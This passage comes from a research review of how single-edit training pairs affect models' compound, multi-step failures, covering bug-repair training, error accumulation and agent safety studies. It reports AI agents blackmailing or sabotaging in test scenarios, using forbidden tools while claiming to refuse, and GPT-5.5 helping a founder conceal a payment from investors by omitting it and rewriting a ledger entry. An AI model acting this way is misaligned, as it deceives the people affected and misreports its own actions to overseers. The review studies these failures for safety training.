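| A language model reversed a real change | 9.2% (± 1.7) |

The last three results are too close to separate, so rule-based changes, which are much like mutations, were about as useful as reversed real changes. Deliberate alterations by a language model did worst. In the third row, the model also wrote the faulty code, but its errors were accidental because it had not been asked for a bug.

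In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared deliberate and accidental bugs more directly. They asked an agent either to insert a bug or to add a feature, and kept the features that accidentally broke an existing test. A 32-billion-parameter model already trained on other bugs solved 49.9 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Training it on 1,200 more repairs of deliberate bugs left that score unchanged, while training it on the same number of repairs of accidental bugs raised the score to 51.9 percent.

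That gain is small. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) put the typical standard error of a comparison on this benchmark at about two points in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, although Sonwane and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging three runs. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the same supervised training on accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1 to 40.4 percent. Reinforcement learning on those bugs raised it to 42.2 percent.

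Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a single model both to insert bugs and to repair them. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on a harder benchmark, and it stayed ahead of a model trained on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. When simply asked to insert bugs, the model drifted towards trivial one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1, and training on these improved it least. Removing large pieces of code worked better, and combining this with reversing past changes worked best.

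The model also learned less from a fixed collection of bugs saved from earlier runs than from bugs it generated as it trained. One explanation, from *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), is that a model's own errors change as it learns, so errors prepared in advance gradually stop matching them. The paper's remedy is to simulate errors during training. Single-edit negatives made once, from an early version of a model, would probably become less relevant in the same way.

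### One inserted error or several

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the number of inserted errors. Wu and colleagues put between one and four in each altered solution but never compared one with four. Earlier bug detectors mentioned by He and colleagues used one, three or five inserted bugs for each correct program, and some had very low precision on real code. But the detectors also differed in other ways, so their results don't show whether the number of inserted bugs mattered.

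Yang and colleagues came close to a direct test. They created 10,092 tasks by combining bugs from the same file or module, which makes the bugs more likely to interact than the random pairs in the Apache study. The combined bugs broke a median of 15 tests, compared with three to seven for the other sources. However, the researchers left them out when they compared training data. In a separate experiment, training on repairs of harder bugs did not clearly improve results, so training on combined bugs wouldn't necessarily help more just because they are harder to fix.

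Accidental bugs are both more natural and larger than deliberate ones, so their small advantage could come from either property. Those that Sonwane and colleagues collected involved 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.3 for deliberate bugs, and about ten times as much changed text. The advantage also didn't clearly extend to the 40 test issues whose solutions involve several files, which are probably the closest match to compound failures. Over three runs, or 120 attempts, the model solved one of these before the extra training, two after training on accidental bugs, and three after training on *SWE-smith* bugs, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

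Wei and colleagues built bugs on top of earlier bugs. When the model failed to repair an inserted bug, they applied its failed repair to the faulty code and gave the model the resulting code as a new problem. They call these "higher-order" bugs. They stopped at the second order to avoid too much overlap with existing bugs. The method is attractive because it combines an inserted error with one the model made itself.

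But such a bug doesn't always contain two faults. Suppose the inserted bug deletes the lines of the dosage program that add paracetamol from other products. A failed repair might restore those lines but multiply the paracetamol from other products by the number of doses. The program would still have one fault, but a different one. Wei and colleagues also never trained a model without higher-order bugs for comparison, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from those bugs.

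One of their checks on the original inserted bugs could help identify joint harm. For each changed file, they restored only that file and required at least one failing test to pass. Joint harm meets this requirement, but two changes that each break exactly the same tests by themselves do not. A trainer could apply the same check to combined edits in an answer.

*SWE-Hub* (2026) reports that local edits tend to cause failures close to the changed code, so it introduces a separate tool for bugs whose effects cross from one part of a program to another. This is a reason to insert errors that interact, rather than just more errors. If a solution contains four unrelated errors, a model could learn to catch each one without learning what two of them do together.

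## Safety training and failures that span many steps

Agents may take hundreds of steps on a single task, so even rare errors add up. If each step goes wrong independently with probability q, the chance of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Over 100 steps, a model with a 1 percent chance of error at each step makes at least one error 63 percent of the time. At 0.1 percent, the figure is 9.5 percent. So if single-edit training makes individual errors rarer, it also reduces failures from accumulated errors, even if the model learns nothing about combinations of errors.

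Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task a model can complete. Let p = 1 − q be the chance of getting a step right. If one error ruins the task and the model never corrects itself, its success rate falls to s after about

H = ln s / ln p

steps. With s at one half, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right lasts about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9 percent right lasts about 693.

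Lowering the error rate helps even more when a failure requires two errors, but only if the errors are independent. The last column of the table shows what happens if the first error instead raises the error rate to 10 percent for the rest of the task.

| Error rate per step | At least one error in 100 steps | At least two, independent | At least two, if the first makes others likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
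| 1% | 63% | 26% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 8.6% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes double errors 57 times rarer if the errors are independent, and still about seven times rarer if one error makes others more likely. Dependence can also make failures rarer than the formula predicts. For example, a model that gets every step wrong in one conversation out of 100, and none wrong in the others, has the same average error rate of 1 percent but fails in only 1 percent of conversations.

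None of this applies to joint harm, as in the 6 g paracetamol answer. If both steps pass the check individually, neither counts towards q, so a lower q doesn't make the combination less likely.

### Errors that make later errors likelier

Sinha and colleagues tested how models' accuracy changes over many turns. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would not reach that failure rate until turn 69.

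Part of the decline came from the conversation getting longer. To isolate the effect of errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They checked only whether the model added the right number to its previous total, so carrying a wrong total forward didn't count as a new error. Models became less accurate as the share of mistakes in the history increased. Length alone barely affected models with more than 200 billion parameters, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

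Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors didn't lower accuracy. If so, the protection might not extend to tasks in which a model has to build on its earlier work.

The researchers also read descriptions of failed runs from three tests of agents. They judged that about 20 percent of the failures on general assistant tasks, 33 percent on online shopping and 48 percent on simulated household tasks resembled this effect. They acknowledge that it is often a matter of opinion whether a step in such tasks is correct.

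As with cascades, ordinary single-edit pairs give a model little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. To lower the error rate after a mistake, a trainer could put the mistake in the prompt and train the model to prefer a continuation that corrects it over one that builds on it.

### Errors that persist

An error can also spread without causing new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning switched off, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a running count, add two numbers and report whether the record's code had appeared before. The count was correct at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs.

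Serval then changed one count in the model's history by adding 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and still hadn't corrected it 20 steps later. When a reminder of the correct count preceded each later message, the model recovered within two steps in every run.

Each count after the change followed correctly from the one before it. A detector that compared each step only with the previous one would find a single error, while one that compared the counts with the ledger would find dozens. In a long output, an edit can also differ from a natural error. If a trainer changes one count in a finished ledger and leaves the rest alone, the next line returns to the correct number, which this model never did. The edited copy would look more natural if the trainer had the model rewrite everything after the change.

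The error rate also rose with length when the model had made no earlier error of the same kind. The model made its first mistake about repeated codes at a rate of 0.19 percent per step in the first 200 steps and 1.1 percent per step after that. If the rate had stayed at 0.19 percent, about 11 of the 20 runs would have contained such a mistake by the end, but 19 did. In the second half, the model missed 4 of 100 repeats that were 5 or 40 steps apart, and 20 of 80 that were 150 steps apart. It also began to report new codes as repeats.

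A chatbot that forgets a cold remedy mentioned much earlier in a conversation makes a similar mistake. Short training examples would not prepare it for this, however well chosen the edits.

Extra text can cause errors too. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each message, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, but there was no clear effect on how well the model handled individual records. In all eight runs that repeated the task's rules before every step, the model made a mistake about repeated codes within 25 steps.

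These were toy tasks, and Serval's main experiments used one small model. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 620 science problems. They split each problem into 3 to 13 interdependent turns, then introduced a plausible flaw, such as altered data or a misleading suggestion about which method to use. For comparison, the same model also solved the problem without the flaw.

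Of the failures that spread beyond the turn where they appeared, 82.9 percent lasted until the end, and the models recovered from the rest. The flaws came from outside the models, so they may have been less likely to correct them than to correct their own errors. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that small models trained on inserted errors often failed to correct natural ones.

Many failures also appeared late. When the flaw was altered data, 58 percent of the failures began at least two turns after it, and when the flaw was a misattributed citation, 74 percent did. A rater who read only the next reply would have missed these late failures. Flawed evidence cut the share of problems solved by 22 percentage points on average, but the models mostly kept advancing through the task, and the measure of that progress fell by only about one point.

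One misleading suggestion reduced accuracy by 45 points, and three reduced it by 72. If each suggestion independently had a 45 percent chance of ruining a solution, three would have ruined 83 percent of solutions. The actual drop was smaller, probably because some solutions were robust to this kind of flaw however often it occurred.

### Training on scenarios close to the test

Trainers could try to prevent failures that span many steps by showing a model good behaviour in the situations that cause them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried this with its Claude models. In the fictional test scenarios, an agent had a strong goal that it could reach unethically, such as by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs on average.

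The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model didn't take the unethical option. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them. The table compares the result with those from their other training sets.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Scenarios close to the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
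| Such scenarios, with better reasoning in the responses | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same method, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

To get better reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as to think carefully about its role and act transparently. They removed these instructions before training. The model refused the unethical option in both sets of transcripts, but it explained its decision in terms of ethics and values more often when it had the extra instructions. The differences remained similar when every training set contained 8,000 transcripts.

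In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the model helps them think it through. The model has no tools and isn't itself tempted to misbehave. Even so, training on this data worked as well as training on 28 times as much data from scenarios close to the test. It also generalized better, since the resulting model did best on the overall measure of misbehaviour in a separate, broader assessment.

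Much of the benefit came from the last stage of preparing the data, in which Claude compared each response with the relevant part of its constitution (the document describing the values Anthropic wants it to have) and rewrote the response to fit. Without this stage, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of 1 percent.

All of these training sets consisted of good demonstrations, with no single-edit negatives, so they can't show how well training on edits would work. But they do suggest a difficulty. If a trainer takes a transcript in which an agent explains why blackmail would be wrong and then declines, and changes only the final action, both outputs begin with the same explanation. That explanation cancels in the DPO loss, so the pair doesn't directly train the model in the reasoning that seems to have made the difference here.

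A trainer could instead edit only the explanation, not the action, for example by having the agent decline only because it might get caught. It is unknown whether training on such pairs would generalize as well as training on good demonstrations.

The tests are also weak evidence about compound failures, because one clearly unethical decision is enough to fail them. An agent that avoids blackmail could still do harm through a series of steps that look acceptable.

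### From chat to tools

The success of the advice data is surprising because other chat-based safety training has transferred poorly to agents. Kutasov and colleagues say that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tool use. They think this lack of tool use largely caused the misbehaviour in their tests. Adding tool descriptions to training conversations made the model improve somewhat faster, even when the tools weren't useful.

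*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) compared two models with and without tools in 1,500 generated scenarios, where they had to handle financial transactions under fixed rules. Both models followed the rules perfectly when they could only write text. Given the same prompts and rules but able to carry out the transactions themselves, they broke the rules in up to 85 percent of cases.

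A model can also refuse in words while doing what it refuses to do. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with tools that gave access to sensitive records. In 219 runs, a model used a forbidden tool but refused in its final reply, even though its instructions required it to check that each action was authorized. In some of these runs, the model may have looked up the data and then decided not to share it, which is better than sharing it. But a trainer who compared only the final replies would label these runs as safe.

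Changing the instructions also had a large effect, moving the share of runs without a forbidden action by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) offers an explanation for such results. Preference training usually compares two responses to a short prompt. An agent receives far more information, much of it irrelevant, and isn't told which parts matter for safety. It can also choose from a much wider range of actions, see their results and adjust its plans. The software around the model may add memory and prompts that change how it reasons. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that any of these differences may prevent good behaviour in training from carrying over, and that training an agent with one set of tools might not protect it when it uses another.

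They describe the evidence for this as preliminary. The advice data contained no tool use, but training on it still improved behaviour in agentic tests, so chat training can transfer to agentic tasks. What the conversations teach may matter more than their format.

A single-edit negative is limited by the output it starts from. An edited chat reply can show the model a worse reply, but not a harmful series of tool calls. Editing runs in which an agent uses tools would avoid this problem, although each pair would still cover only one change.

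### Transfer to new tasks

Safety may also be harder to carry over to new tasks than ordinary competence. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, using a result from control theory, which studies how to steer a system such as an aircraft. In their model, a task specifies how much each kind of deviation from the desired state matters. For each task, one controller performs best when disturbances are random, and another performs best against the worst disturbances of a limited total size. They treat the second as the safe controller.

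They compare how sharply each controller changes when the task changes slightly. The measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of the change in the controller to the change in the task. A learner that has seen only some tasks has to fill in the gaps between them, which is harder where the right answer changes sharply. Under certain conditions, they prove that

L(safe) ≥ [ α³ / ( a(2 + 4b²r) ) ] · L(ordinary)

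Here a measures how strongly the system's current state affects its next state, b measures how strongly the controller's actions affect it, and r is larger when the controller is penalized less for acting. The factor α, between 0 and 1, depends on how far the extreme values of these quantities coincide. If α, b and r all equal 1, the number in square brackets is 1/(6a). With a at 0.01, the safe controller's constant is at least about 17 times the ordinary one's. With a at 0.25, the number is only 0.67, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the safe controller changes more sharply, although it consistently did in simulations.

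Medical advice can behave in a similar way. Suppose a user with a headache mentions already taking a cold remedy that provides 2 g of paracetamol a day. An adviser thinking only about pain relief has little reason to change the answer, but considering safety requires changing it considerably. This is only an analogy, since the theorem covers disturbances in linear systems.

Slutzky and colleagues also trained a small neural network to fly a simulated four-rotor drone by imitating one of three teachers. One teacher ignored safety, another avoided forbidden areas, and a third was prepared for forces that might disturb its flight. In another experiment, a version of Llama 3.2 with about one billion parameters learned customer-management tasks from GPT-5.2. As the safe teacher, GPT-5.2 had instructions to take precautions, such as telling users before saving their personal information. The table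 shows how far each student's actions were from its teacher's. The two settings use different scales.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignored safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoided forbidden areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Prepared for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer management | Ignored safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
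| Customer management | Took precautions | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The students copied all the teachers about equally well on the customer-management tasks they had trained on, but on new tasks the student of the safe teacher did much worse. The gap was far larger for the quadcopter. The researchers measured imitation rather than accidents, so the results don't show how dangerous the students were. The language model was also very small, and the researchers didn't test preference training. Still, the results suggest that a set of single-edit negatives shouldn't be judged only by how well the model handles new edits to familiar tasks.

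Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, reports a more hopeful result from preference training. Plaut tested models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent uses simulated tools and an evaluator scores its safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. With one evaluator, four open-weight models that had already been safety-trained by their developers scored only between 1.4 and 1.7 for safety, while the GPT-5 models tested scored between 2.2 and 2.6.

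Plaut trained the four models with DPO on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. Safety improved greatly on the unseen tasks, even when scored by a different evaluator from the one that labelled the training pairs. Plaut then trained the models to be more helpful, and they kept 84 percent of the safety gain, measured against models trained only for helpfulness.

One task is to give a patient "a larger dosage of Metformin", a diabetes drug, with no amount specified. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it into the patient's record. After training, it asked the user which dose to enter. A habit of asking before acting could prevent many compound failures, because the agent pauses before it has done any harm, whatever the later steps would have been.

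The safer models were also consistently less helpful. The training data included runs in which stronger models gathered the missing information and then completed the task safely, but none of the trained models learned to do this reliably. This seems compatible with the argument by Slutzky and colleagues, since general caution is a simple rule that applies to many tasks, while the safest way to finish a task depends on its details.

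Plaut's pairs also differed from single-edit pairs because each contained two complete runs, usually by different models, with safety scores at least two points apart. The preferred run could therefore demonstrate a whole approach to the task. A pair of runs that differ in one step might teach the model only to avoid that step.

### Harmful sequences of ordinary requests

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated case of compound failure. A fictional founder who is closing down a company asks GPT-5.5, working as an agent on his laptop, to tell investors that they will share $180,000. The agent notifies all 11 investors. It then reads files showing that the company's lawyer had told the founder not to send the notice yet, and that $35,000 had gone to the founder's personal account.

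An investor asks why the figure is so low, and the agent drafts a friendly reply that leaves out the payment. The founder then calls the record of the payment outdated and asks the agent to tidy the file. The agent replaces the record with a general entry for closing costs. It refuses only when the founder asks it to rewrite board minutes to suggest that the board had approved the payment.

The agent refused only the request that looks most clearly wrong without context. Sending a notice, answering briefly and correcting a spreadsheet are ordinary office work, and they become part of a cover-up only in light of the lawyer's instruction, the payment and the investor's question. By the time the agent altered the spreadsheet, though, it had seen enough to recognize that step as wrong. A trainer who started from the full history could therefore use the edit as a single-edit negative, but one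 who used only the last request and response would probably label it acceptable.

This is one transcript from a search designed to find failures, so we can't use it to estimate how often they happen. In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 refused to send the notice. In a third, it warned the lawyer and the investors against the founder's instructions.

Some recent training methods evaluate whole runs, which should make failures that span many steps easier to label. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, describes one method that turns a model's own failed runs into examples of how to repair them. Another method separately scores the choice of tools, the details of each tool call and the final response. Neither method limits a training example to a single error.

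Judging a whole run does not show where it went wrong. *CORRECT* (2025) presents a tool that looks for the earliest decisive error made by a group of agents. In one failed run, human annotators chose step 4, where an agent had not searched a document thoroughly. The tool flagged step 12, where a similar mistake was more obvious. The paper describes runs with several errors as uncommon in practice, but also as the main cases in which the tool's choice differs from the annotators'. A trainer who relied on such a tool to choose which step to correct could train on a later error and leave the original one in place.

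Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that combining challenges in a model's input can also defeat its safety training, even when the model mostly withstands each one alone. This finding concerns what the model reads, not errors in what it writes.

### No direct test

A further search found no study that directly tests whether single-edit training protects against compound failures. The closest result comes from *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested a reward model on pairs of a sound solution and a flawed copy, and reports results separately for seven kinds of flaw. The model scored the sound solution higher in 97.8 percent of pairs when the flaw was an arithmetic error, and in 99.7 percent when the copy used the wrong operation.

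Those results have no category for copies with two flaws. Seven kinds of flaw form 21 pairs, so a basic test of them would take little extra work. The results would probably be encouraging if both flaws were obvious. A more demanding test would include masking and joint harm.
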